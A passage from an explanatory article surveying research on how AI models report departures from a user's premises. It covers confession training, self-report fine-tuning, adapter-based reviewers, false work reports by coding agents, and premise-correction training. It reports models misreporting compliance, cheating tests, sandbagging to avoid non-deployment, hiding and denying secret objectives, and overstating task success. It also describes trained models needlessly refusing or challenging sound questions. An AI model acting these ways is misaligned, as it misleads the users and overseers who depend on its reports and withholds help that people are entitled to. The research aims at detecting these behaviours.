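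In one example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef with sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model didn't keep to those lengths but labeled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" anyway, falsely restating the requested lengths as the actual ones. In its confession, it listed the word counts as an instruction and reported that it had not complied.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that cheats on a task might still confess. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, cheating earns more reward on average. In the confession, a lie might also fool the judge half the time, but a model that cheated can show exactly how it did so. If this evidence convinces the judge more than half the time, confessing honestly earns more reward than lying.

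OpenAI tested this idea by using a judge that was bad at counting words to reward both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to trick the judge in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its violations.

Confession training also doesn't require known answers, unlike the prover-verifier games described earlier, so developers could use it for tasks such as summarizing contracts. But the judge has to recognize a violation or at least find the evidence for one convincing. If the judge misreads a definition the same way the model does, it may reward a false report of compliance.

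### What the 4.4% measures

OpenAI reports that, averaged across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model violated its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all answers. The share of violations it left unconfessed depends on how often it violated its instructions. If half the answers contained a violation, the model would have left about 9% of its violations unconfessed, but if 5% did, it would have left 88% unconfessed.

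*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that in 11 of the 12 evaluations, the model confessed at least half the time when it misbehaved. The article also breaks down the combined results of five hallucination tests.

| Outcome | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| No hallucination, no confession | 42.2% |
| Hallucination, confession | 39.2% |
| No hallucination, false confession | 11.0% |
| Hallucination, no confession | 2.9% |

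These shares add up to 95.3%, and the article doesn't explain the other 4.7%. Leaving that remainder aside, the model failed to confess about 7% of its hallucinations (2.9 / 42.1) and confessed to a hallucination in about 21% of the answers that had none (11 / 53.2).

Like false flags, false confessions would be a bigger problem in everyday use. If 5% of answers were off-premise and the same rates applied, only about 19% of confessions would be right. The false-alarm rate might be lower on ordinary requests, because these tests were designed to make the model hallucinate.

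Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference. When it had misbehaved, the trained model more often identified the instruction it had violated, while the untrained model was more often unsure whether the behavior had occurred.

The trained model did worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. In this test, the model read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases, in which it admitted that it gave wrong answers but not that it did so to stay below the threshold. A reviewer would still learn that the answers were wrong, but in a premise disclosure the reason can matter more, because "this figure may be wrong" is much harder to check than "this figure uses compound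 interest."

Training may improve a model's confessions without making it more honest. If the model wasn't hiding its violations before training, it may only have learned to report them more thoroughly. That would be less useful against a model that deliberately deceives people, but a reviewer of answers that depart from their premises may need thoroughness more than honesty.

### Misreadings that the model has not noticed

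Almost all the missed confessions came from what OpenAI calls genuine confusion, in which the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. This suggests that the model was rarely being deceptive, but it is a problem for premise disclosure because many answers that depart from their premises come from this kind of confusion.

Suppose a model asked for simple interest overlooks the word "simple" and calculates compound interest. In its confession, it might list the instruction as "calculate the interest on 10,000 at 5% over three years" and sincerely but wrongly report that it complied. The same can happen when a model reverts to a word's usual meaning or adds a fact that seems too obvious to mention.

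Confessions should work better when the model has noticed the problem but left it out of the answer. The omissions Chen and colleagues counted suggest there are many such departures to recover. Writing a confession also gives the model a second chance to notice a departure, because it must go through the instructions one at a time. In the chef's letter, the model went back to the first sentence and found that the word count seemed wrong. How often this works for misreadings is unknown.

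Reading the model's reasoning is another way to find departures, and Barak and colleagues consider it complementary to confessions. A confession covers a fixed set of questions, so it can miss problems nobody thought to ask about, while the reasoning may reveal them by accident. But confessions work even when a model writes no reasoning. In an early comparison, an AI monitor looking for the influence of hints or biases often did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though confessions improved the results in some tests. Barak and colleagues expect a comparison based on cheating on tasks to be fairer.

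The reasoning can also be misleading. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash often answered no to both. It reasoned correctly from the hemispheres on the first question, but on the second it argued that "south of" is not meaningful for places on different continents. The share of pairs with systematic contradictions like this ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini. The wording of a question may change which facts a model recalls, so not every contradiction proves that the model chose its answer first and justified it afterward. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the low rates for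 the reasoning models are encouraging. But a reviewer who reads only one of the two arguments could easily find it convincing.

### Training models to admit mistakes

Self-report fine-tuning teaches a model to admit its mistakes. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The model gives a wrong answer in half of them. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly.

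Researchers tested the trained model on longer tasks in which it was given a hidden objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and told to keep it confidential. When questioned directly, the original model always denied having a hidden objective. The trained model nearly always admitted it, with an F1 score of 0.98. This score combines the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

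This is an impressive result from such simple training, but disclosing the secret objective was easier than disclosing a misreading. The objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat it. When a model misreads "simple interest", nothing in its instructions states the mistake.

In another experiment, Li, Phuong and Tan collected difficult questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. When they trained it to report that these answers were false, most of the improvement in honesty on other tasks disappeared. When they trained it to defend its usual wrong answers and reject the right ones, much of the improvement returned. The training therefore seems to teach a model to report what it takes to be true, so a model that takes its interpretation of a request to be correct will report that it followed the request.

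The method also damages the model's ordinary answers. Li, Phuong and Tan found no significant loss on three difficult benchmarks once they prompted the model to reason step by step. But in a 2026 follow-up, *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested the original method on factual questions that GPT-4.1 could answer before this training. The trained model got 43% of them wrong, compared with 9% for the untrained model. Training on the model's own mistakes instead of invented ones reduced the error rate to 11%, but also removed much of the benefit on the hidden-objective tasks.

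In the follow-up, researchers showed two trained models wrong answers and asked whether they were correct. Both models rejected 89% of the wrong answers they would never have given themselves, but when the wrong answers were ones they tended to give, one model rejected 47% and the other 27%. Some of this gap is expected, since a model gives certain wrong answers because they seem plausible to it. That same plausibility makes it hard for a model to find its own misreadings. The experiment used only GPT-4.1, and mostly one training run for each version, so the exact percentages may not hold for other models.

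### A separate reporter inside the model

Confessions keep the reward for honesty separate from the reward for answering, but the same model learns from both. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) goes further by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that a developer can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model answers the user, so training the reporter can't make the answers worse. The developer then switches the adapter on and adds an instruction to review the answer for a particular kind of problem, and the model writes a review ending in "pass" or "fail". Users never see the review, and the main model can't use it in later answers.

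They tested this on a version of Llama 3.3 that other researchers had deliberately trained to have strange habits and to deny them. One habit was mentioning countries' populations in parentheses, even when they were irrelevant.

| Reviewer | Problem answers detected | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The altered model, without the adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3, reading the answers | 46.1% | 98.3% |
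| The altered model, with the best adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The ordinary model could judge only from the text, which doesn't show that an irrelevant population figure comes from a trained habit. In this test, self-report did much better than an outside reader because the reporter had access to the altered model's internal states. The reporter sometimes named the habit in its review.

Off-premise answers are different because an outside reader can usually compare them with the request. A model reporting on its own answer has a larger advantage over that reader when the departure leaves no trace in the answer, such as when it summarizes a contract using the everyday meaning of a term without saying so.

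The training data also limit what the reporter is likely to catch. Dietz and colleagues selected examples in which the model seemed to be aware of its misbehavior, because they didn't want to train the reporter to invent faults. This is sensible for detecting concealment, but it leaves out cases where the model misreads a request without realizing it. They also trained each version only once and reported the result from the best of two to four review instructions, so the 96.6% figure may be somewhat too high.

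A separate channel for honesty doesn't always help. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Anthropic, 2025) tested several ways of getting honest answers from a varied set of dishonest models. Training the ordinary assistant to report honestly raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five kinds of test. The researchers also trained models to use a specially marked section only for honest statements, but none of these attempts worked better than the general honesty training. The models told the same lies in the marked section as elsewhere. Split Personality Training separates the reporter more thoroughly than a marked section does, which may be why it worked better, but the two studies used different models and tests.

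### False reports from coding agents

Developers already rely on models' reports of their own work. A coding agent may edit dozens of files and then summarize what it did, and the developer often reads only the summary. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied such summaries in real conversations between developers and agents.

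The study examined 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then corrected or admitted were wrong. It sorted them into four categories with eleven subtypes. Some claims belong to more than one category, so the category shares add up to more than 100%.

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported that all changes were in place, but some of the page's controls still lacked the requested drop-down menu. |
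| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14, but it contained 10. |
| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for the silence without evidence that isolated it. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was part of a code change that had been merged an hour before the fix existed. |

The drop-down menu is a good example of an agent dropping a condition and falsely reporting that it had complied. The agent really had changed one form, and the program had built successfully, but the agent had not done everything the user asked for. It gave a careful reader no warning of this, unlike the models in the earlier examples, which described a problem in prose but left it in the code, or corrected an impossible problem and marked it "solved".

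Yang and colleagues included a claim only if a user noticed something wrong, complained, and got the agent to admit it. Their shares are therefore likely to give too much weight to errors with visible effects, such as a program that won't start. A plausible but wrong interest figure might never produce a complaint. The collection also can't show how often agents deny an error when challenged, because it includes only admissions.

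To estimate how common false claims are, the researchers separately sampled 435 reports, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and checked them against the agents' records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and three or more in 57. Their published detection results suggest that about a fifth of the claims they could settle were false or unsupported. The developers in this sample had chosen to publish their logs and were mostly early adopters, so the rate may differ elsewhere. Some of the claims were minor, and the researchers didn't measure how many developers had believed them.

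Yang and colleagues then tested whether another AI could catch the false claims. They gave GPT-6 Astra each report and the agent's earlier actions, but not the later conversation. In one version, they only asked the model to find unfaithful claims. In the other, called FaithDetector, the model identified each checkable claim, compared it with the records, and used the categories above as a guide.

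| | Simple request | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| False claims detected | 59.7% | 87.0% |
| Alarms that were right | 78.8% | 90.9% |

For example, one agent reported that it had built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught this, but the simple request missed it. The comparison doesn't show how much the categories helped, because the two versions also differed in procedure. The researchers acknowledge that their own annotations may share some errors with the detector.

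### Self-report or an outside check?

An outside check compares the answer with the user's words without relying on the model's account of what it did. For example, the verifier built by An and colleagues compares a proved theorem with the original problem. FaithDetector instead compares an agent's claims with the agent's records. A completely truthful report can still describe work the user didn't ask for, so a check for off-premise answers has to start from the request.

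Self-report has an advantage when neither the request nor the answer contains the information a checker needs. Lie detection doesn't fully solve this problem because, as Anthropic points out, a lie detector scores only assertions, and a model can conceal a lot without asserting anything false. If an agent writes "Done" without mentioning an assumption it made, a checker may have little to examine, but could still look for each of the user's conditions in the finished work.

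An outside check has the advantage when the model has misread something, provided the checker doesn't misread it too. Let n be the share of off-premise answers in which the model has noticed the departure, h the share of those that it reports, and c the share of all off-premise answers that the outside check catches. If the two methods fail independently, then:

share missed by both = (1 − n × h) × (1 − c)

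Suppose the model has noticed 60% of its departures and reports 93% of those, roughly its confession rate in the hallucination tests. Suppose also that an outside checker catches 60% of off-premise answers. Of 50 such answers, self-report alone would miss about 22, the checker alone would miss 20, and both together would miss about 9. The 60% for noticed departures is invented, and nobody has measured the other two rates for off-premise answers. But the calculation shows that improving honesty has a limit, because self-report alone would still miss 20 even if the model reported every departure it had noticed.

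The two methods won't be fully independent in practice. In tests by Thota and colleagues, two models from different companies misread the redefined AB in the same way, so using one to check the other would probably have confirmed the wrong answer. It might help to instruct the checker more specifically to quote each definition from the request and find where the answer applies it.

A model's report can also influence the checker. Yang and colleagues describe an AI system that learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores from an AI judge but not its accuracy. It would therefore be safer to give the checker only the request and the answer, then compare its findings with the model's report. If the model reports full compliance but the checker finds that the calculation doesn't use simple interest, the reviewer knows to reread the word "simple" in the request.

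## Does training models to keep to premises make them less helpful?

Training a model to keep to its premises doesn't have to make it less accurate, and in several recent experiments accuracy rose. The drawbacks tend to be refusals, needless questions and objections to sound premises. Telling a model to check premises without training it to do so has produced some of the worst results.

A model can become less helpful by getting more tasks wrong, declining to answer, annoying its users or taking up their time. The experiments below measure model behavior directly, but mostly on tasks related to premise disclosure. Two earlier results do show lower accuracy. Prover-verifier training produced only half the gain of ordinary training, and the largest model that Sun and colleagues trained to list its facts lost 3.7 to 11.7 points on competition math.

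### Rewarding answers that stay within the evidence

In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, to answer questions from supplied documents. For some questions a necessary document was missing, so the right response was "I don't know".

The reward depends on how well the model did before this training. If x was its share of correct responses and y its share of wrong answers, then:

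reward = +y for a correct response, 0 for refusing an answerable question, −x for a wrong answer

On the training dataset, Llama initially answered 54.1% of questions correctly and 32.8% wrongly. At those rates, the reward for a right answer is 0.328 and the penalty for a wrong one is 0.541, so on an answerable question a guess beats a refusal only if it has more than a 62% chance of being right (0.541 / 0.869). Ordinary reinforcement learning gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so any guess with a chance of being right beats a refusal.

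The method also grades individual steps. The model makes several attempts at each question, and a verifier checks whether each step uses only the evidence that the question requires. Training reinforces only the supported steps in attempts that score above average and penalizes only the unsupported steps in the others. It therefore gives little reward to a lucky guess based on an irrelevant document, and little penalty to a sound step in a failed attempt.

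The next table averages results across three sets of questions. "Correct" includes rightly refusing an unanswerable question, and the refusal columns are 100% minus the published rates.

| Training | Llama: correct | Llama: wrong | Llama: needless refusal | Qwen: correct | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: needless refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 30.4% | 7.3% | 67.8% | 16.2% | 16.0% |
| Examples of refusals (CRaFT) | 57.1% | 10.4% | 32.5% | 58.0% | 8.8% | 33.2% |
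| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 80.7% | 16.1% | 3.2% | 82.8% | 14.4% | 2.8% |
| FaithRL | 84.3% | 9.8% | 5.9% | 82.4% | 7.3% | 10.3% |

FaithRL roughly halved Qwen's wrong answers compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, with almost no loss of accuracy. But Qwen needlessly refused to answer 10.3% of the time instead of 2.8%, and 18.4% instead of 5.3% on the dataset used for training. The reward probably explains much of this. Qwen made fewer errors to begin with, so under the reward formula a guess was worthwhile only at about 78% confidence or higher. A developer who wanted a model that answers more often could lower the penalty for wrong answers.

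Older methods that teach refusal by example did much worse. With CRaFT, both models needlessly refused about a third of the time and were less accurate than before any training.

An incomplete version of FaithRL also loses accuracy. Qwen scored 79.8% with the new reward alone and 77.8% with the step checks alone, compared with 82.4% with both. Someone who tried only one half might have concluded that faithfulness lowers accuracy by several points, when the loss came from leaving out the other half.

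The Qwen model trained to keep to premises also scored 14.6 points higher on school math than its ordinarily trained counterpart, though neither had practiced math. Both had just trained on document questions, so this comparison doesn't show whether either was better at math than the original model.

FaithRL needs training data that marks which documents support each answer, and few everyday requests come with such labels. Removing a document also tests what a model does when information is missing, but not whether it follows a stated premise that conflicts with what it learned in training.

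### Rewarding questions

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to ask questions before answering. The training used exam-style questions with details removed or confident false claims added, along with a hidden checklist of what the model had to find out or correct. A larger model played the user and assigned the rewards.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
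| Answers before the last turn | −2 |
| Asks about nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the checklist | +0.8 |
| Asks about all of it | +1 |
| Gives the right answer on the last turn | +1 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the last turn | −1 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2 |

They trained one version on missing details and another on false claims.

| | Original | Trained on missing details | Trained on false claims |
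|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers when details were missing | 33.2% | 61.5% | 61.7% |
| Right answers when the request had false claims | 44.3% | 62.8% | 54.8% |
| Corrected every false claim before answering | 18.8% | 64.1% | 89.4% |
| Asked a needless question about a request with false claims | 0.8% | 21.0% | 46.3% |
| Right answers on ordinary math problems | 76.0% | 78.0% | 72.0% |

Both versions improved at the intended task and got only slightly worse at ordinary math. But the version trained on false claims asked a needless question in almost half of its conversations about such claims. If each question took the user 20 seconds, 1,000 of these conversations would waste more than two and a half hours, compared with under three minutes for the original model. This version also corrected more claims than the other but got fewer answers right, so the extra caution didn't make it more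 accurate.

On a separate set of clear requests, the original model always answered directly, while the trained versions did so 62.5% and 50% of the time. The published fractions suggest that the set had only eight requests, of which the trained versions answered five and four directly. The reward could easily have caused this drop. As published, it gives −2 for any answer before the last turn, apparently even if the model already has everything it needs, and it rewards the model again for asking about the same item. Nothing in it rewards a prompt answer to a clear request.

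Zhao and colleagues also report large gains on ordinary exams. The version trained on false claims scored 99.2% on medical questions, up from 65.3% and ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 94.3%, and 78.1% on graduate-level science, up from 30.9%. It is hard to see how learning to correct false claims could raise scores this much for a model of that size. Overlap between training and test questions, or a quirk of the scoring, seems at least as likely an explanation, so these gains are poor evidence that such training makes models generally more capable.

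### Training models to challenge false premises

In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) tested premise critique on harder material. They altered 501 problems from 2025 math competitions so that the statement to be proved was false. For example, they changed "has a nonreal root" to "has no nonreal root" in a problem about a polynomial. GPT-5, the best of 11 models, tried to prove the false statement 28.5% of the time.

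They then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of good behavior chosen from a pool of 13,000. In nine tenths of the examples, the model rejected a false statement and recovered the true one. The rest were ordinary problems. After training, the model tried to prove false statements 50.9% of the time, down from 55.5%, and solved 37.9% of the original problems, up from 33.6%. Each change is about as large as the margin of error, so the experiment is weak evidence that the training worked, but it gives no sign that training made the model worse at solving ordinary problems.

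In a similar attempt, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on questions about cancer in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. The fine-tuned model corrected 89% of the false premises, where the original had corrected almost none, but it also challenged all 100 of the sound questions.

A likely explanation is the training data, in which every cancer question had a false premise and the sound questions came from a general science collection. The model could do well in training by treating any mention of cancer as a sign of a false premise. Petrov and colleagues used an even more lopsided mix of flawed and sound examples, but both kinds were math problems from the same sources, so a model couldn't tell them apart by topic. Matching the topics of sound and flawed examples may matter more than balancing their numbers.

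### Instructions that make a model doubt everything

Prompting is easier than training because it only requires adding a sentence or two to the model's instructions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested this on 240 questions from Reddit, half of them with a false premise. Without added instructions, Llama 3.1 8B never explicitly challenged a false premise. When told to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74% of the false premises, but also 57% of the sound questions. In one case, it falsely claimed that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5 7B did worse, challenging 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions.

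The instruction made both models challenge premises more often, but it did not make them better at telling false premises from true ones. Even when a challenge was justified, the models often argued it badly. Only 47% of Llama's replies to false premises, and 61% of Qwen's, contained a correction that an automatic check could validate.

Wagner then used a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether a question is sound. Only the 35% of questions that the probe rated most doubtful came with the instruction to challenge false premises. Llama challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. In this sample, where half the questions had false premises, the share of challenges that were justified rose from 56% to 75%. So the model's internal activity contained some information about which premises were false that the model didn't use when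 it was simply told to look for them.

Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash. They had a program repeatedly rewrite the model's instructions and keep the versions that scored best. A judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 for a full correction of a false premise or a normal answer to a sound question. They also examined 100 real chatbot questions and found a false premise in about 13%. The last column below is an estimate of the average score in ordinary use, calculated from that share and their published results on cancer questions.

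| Instructions to Gemini 3 Flash | False premises fully corrected | Sound questions answered normally | Estimated average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 29% | 100% | 4.63 |
| Tuned on false premises only | 97% | 21% | 2.86 |
| Tuned on both kinds of question | 50% | 96% | 4.65 |
| First decide whether a premise is false | 92% | 5% | 1.66 |

The instructions tuned only on questions with false premises do very well on a test made up entirely of such questions. At these scores, though, they would beat just answering only if more than about 47% of questions had false premises. Tuning on questions with and without false premises corrected many more false premises than the plain instructions did, with about the same average score. The average counts leaving a false belief about cancer uncorrected and quibbling with a good question as equally bad, so whether this tuning is an improvement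 depends on how much worse the first error is.

Wang and colleagues trace the false challenges to weak fact-checking. Given individual premises from these questions and no documents, Gemini recognized 93% of the false ones but accepted only 33% of the true ones. Several of their methods also challenge a question if any one of its premises fails the check, so false challenges become more likely as the number of premises grows. A checker that wrongly rejects 10% of true premises will challenge about 41% of sound questions with five premises (1 − 0.9⁵).

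A model can keep to premises without this kind of fact-checking. To see that an answer used compound interest when the user specified simple, it only has to compare the answer with the request. The recommendation tests by Chen and colleagues were closer to this kind of comparison, because the models could check each request against supplied data, and false alarms were rare (0.55%). Several of those models were also much stronger than Wagner's, so the type of task only partly explains the low rate.

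In Madiraju's experiment, Gemma-4-E2B did worse when instructed to label each question "answer", "ask" or "reject" before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of contradictory questions that it correctly labeled "reject" fell from 30% to 5%. If the instruction had only made the model more cautious, the model would have rejected more of the contradictory questions. The format may have caused the drop, since the model had to pick a label before working on the problem. The result comes from one prompt on one very small model, and Madiraju doesn't claim that it discredits such instructions in general.

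Some instructions do help models avoid trying to prove false statements. When Petrov and colleagues told models to check that a problem was correct before solving it, Qwen3-4B's rate of attempting such proofs fell from 55.5% to 43.7%, a bigger improvement than fine-tuning achieved. Adding repeated self-checking lowered the rate to 32.1%. These figures cover only false statements, so they don't show how often the same instruction would make a model doubt a true one.

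### What users choose when they rate answers

Developers often train models on raters' choices between pairs of answers. If the raters prefer a clean, confident answer to one that states doubts, the training will teach the model to hide doubts.

In one experiment in *Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024), 74 people chose between a plain ChatGPT answer and the same answer with its true statements in bold and its false ones crossed out. They picked the plain version in 223 of 370 choices, or 60%. Another 75 people made the same choice but then had to judge whether a sentence in the answer was true, and waited 30 seconds if they got it wrong. They picked the plain version 51% of the time.

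In a further experiment, people chose between a false answer and an admission that ChatGPT didn't know. They were told which was which, and still picked the false answer 70% of the time. Having to check a sentence afterward barely changed this (68%). One table in the paper lists the 70% as choosing the honest reply, but the text and the statistical analysis list it as choosing the false answer.

A 60% preference sounds mild, but training can amplify it. A common method gives each answer a score r, chosen so that:

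chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

For the plain and marked answers, the difference in scores is ln(223/147), or about 0.417. A model trained only to maximize its score would write the plain version every time, even though 40% of the choices went the other way. Developers usually restrain this by penalizing the model for drifting from its earlier behavior. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result of the training is:

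new odds of the plain version = old odds × e^(0.417/β)

With β at 0.1, a model that initially wrote both versions equally often would end up writing the plain one about 65 times as often as the other. This is only an illustration, because real answers differ in many ways and Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues did not train a model on their ratings.

Their results probably overstate how much users would dislike premise disclosure. Crossed-out text is ugly, and participants said the plain version looked neater. A line such as "assumes annual compounding" is much less intrusive. Listing assumptions also still gives the user an answer, unlike admitting ignorance. In Schröppel's experiment, readers rated the format with labeled premises as more useful than ordinary text, although it didn't help them catch mistakes.

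Training on ratings could therefore lead a model to hide its premises or show them in ways that don't help reviewers. The near-even split among people who had to check a sentence suggests collecting ratings after people have used an answer, rather than when they first see it. Another remedy is to reward honesty separately, as OpenAI did with confessions.

### Following a premise and correcting it

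Training a model to keep to premises can conflict with training it to question them. A model rewarded for never contradicting the user will follow false premises. Rewarding corrections can make a model refuse legitimate hypotheticals, as when Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected a prompt's unusual definition of a NAND gate.

Petrov and colleagues showed that the wording of a request can strongly steer a model. When they asked Qwen3-4B to disprove false statements, it tried to do so 97.7% of the time. When they asked it to prove the same statements, it usually tried to prove them. They regard this as sycophancy, and it is harmful for a user who sincerely believes the false statement. But a mathematician who writes "suppose this were true" at the start of a proof by contradiction wants the model to follow the premise.

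The right response depends on what the user is doing with the premise.

| The user writes | What the user is doing | A suitable answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Suppose π is 3. What is the area of a circle of radius 2?" | Setting the terms | 12 |
| "Since π is exactly 3, what is the area of a circle of radius 2?" | Stating a false belief | About 12.57, with a correction |
| "My account pays 5% simple interest. What will 10,000 earn in three years?" | Reporting something the model can't check | 1,500 |
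| The same question, with account terms that specify annual compounding | Contradicting a document | Both figures, and a note about the conflict |

A reward based only on whether the model contradicted the user will be wrong in at least one of the first two rows. Training would need pairs of examples in which the same false sentence appears once as a supposition and once as a belief, with a different answer rewarded in each case. The training experiments described above didn't use such pairs. Their sound questions were mostly ordinary ones with true premises, so a model could pass every test in those experiments and still refuse to calculate with π = 3.

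Stating the premise in the answer makes the conflict less severe. "The area is 12, using your value of 3 for π" follows the user's premise and also alerts a user who really believed that π is 3. The extra words take a second or two to read, much less time than an argument about whether the user is allowed to assume that value.

### Which costs better training could remove

If keeping to premises inevitably made models worse at their tasks, the models best at stopping when something is wrong should be the worst at finishing ordinary work. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 17 models acting as agents, using 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task but refuse or ask about the other, for example because the instructions conflicted.

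On average, the agents handled 80.6% of the ordinary tasks correctly and stopped in 59.1% of the tasks where they should have. The two abilities had a weak negative correlation (−0.25) across models and kinds of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped correctly 22 percentage points more often than Gemini 3 Flash while losing only about one point on ordinary tasks. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at stopping than older ones. These models differ in size and in much of their training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one method, but it suggests that a large loss of ability is avoidable.

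Stronger models also tend to need less correction. Among the 11 models in *BrokenMath*, those that solved more of the original problems tried to prove fewer false statements (a correlation of −0.68). GPT-5 tried to prove a false statement 20.8% of the time when it could prove the original theorem, and 47.2% when it couldn't. Some of the false challenges by 7- and 8-billion-parameter models may therefore disappear with better models, though Gemini 3 Flash's trouble with cancer questions shows that size alone doesn't guarantee this.

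Accuracy and openness can improve together. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes training that discourages a model from settling on an answer before it has finished reasoning. On hard versions of a number puzzle, accuracy rose by 42 points, to roughly 61%, and the models mentioned misleading content more openly in their reasoning. This is indirect evidence for premise disclosure, since users often don't see a model's reasoning.

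Some drawbacks would remain even with a perfect reward. Even a well-chosen question takes the user's time. A model trained not to go beyond the evidence also leaves out guesses that would have been right. If the user's premise is wrong, such as calling an account's interest simple when it compounds, following it gives the wrong result.
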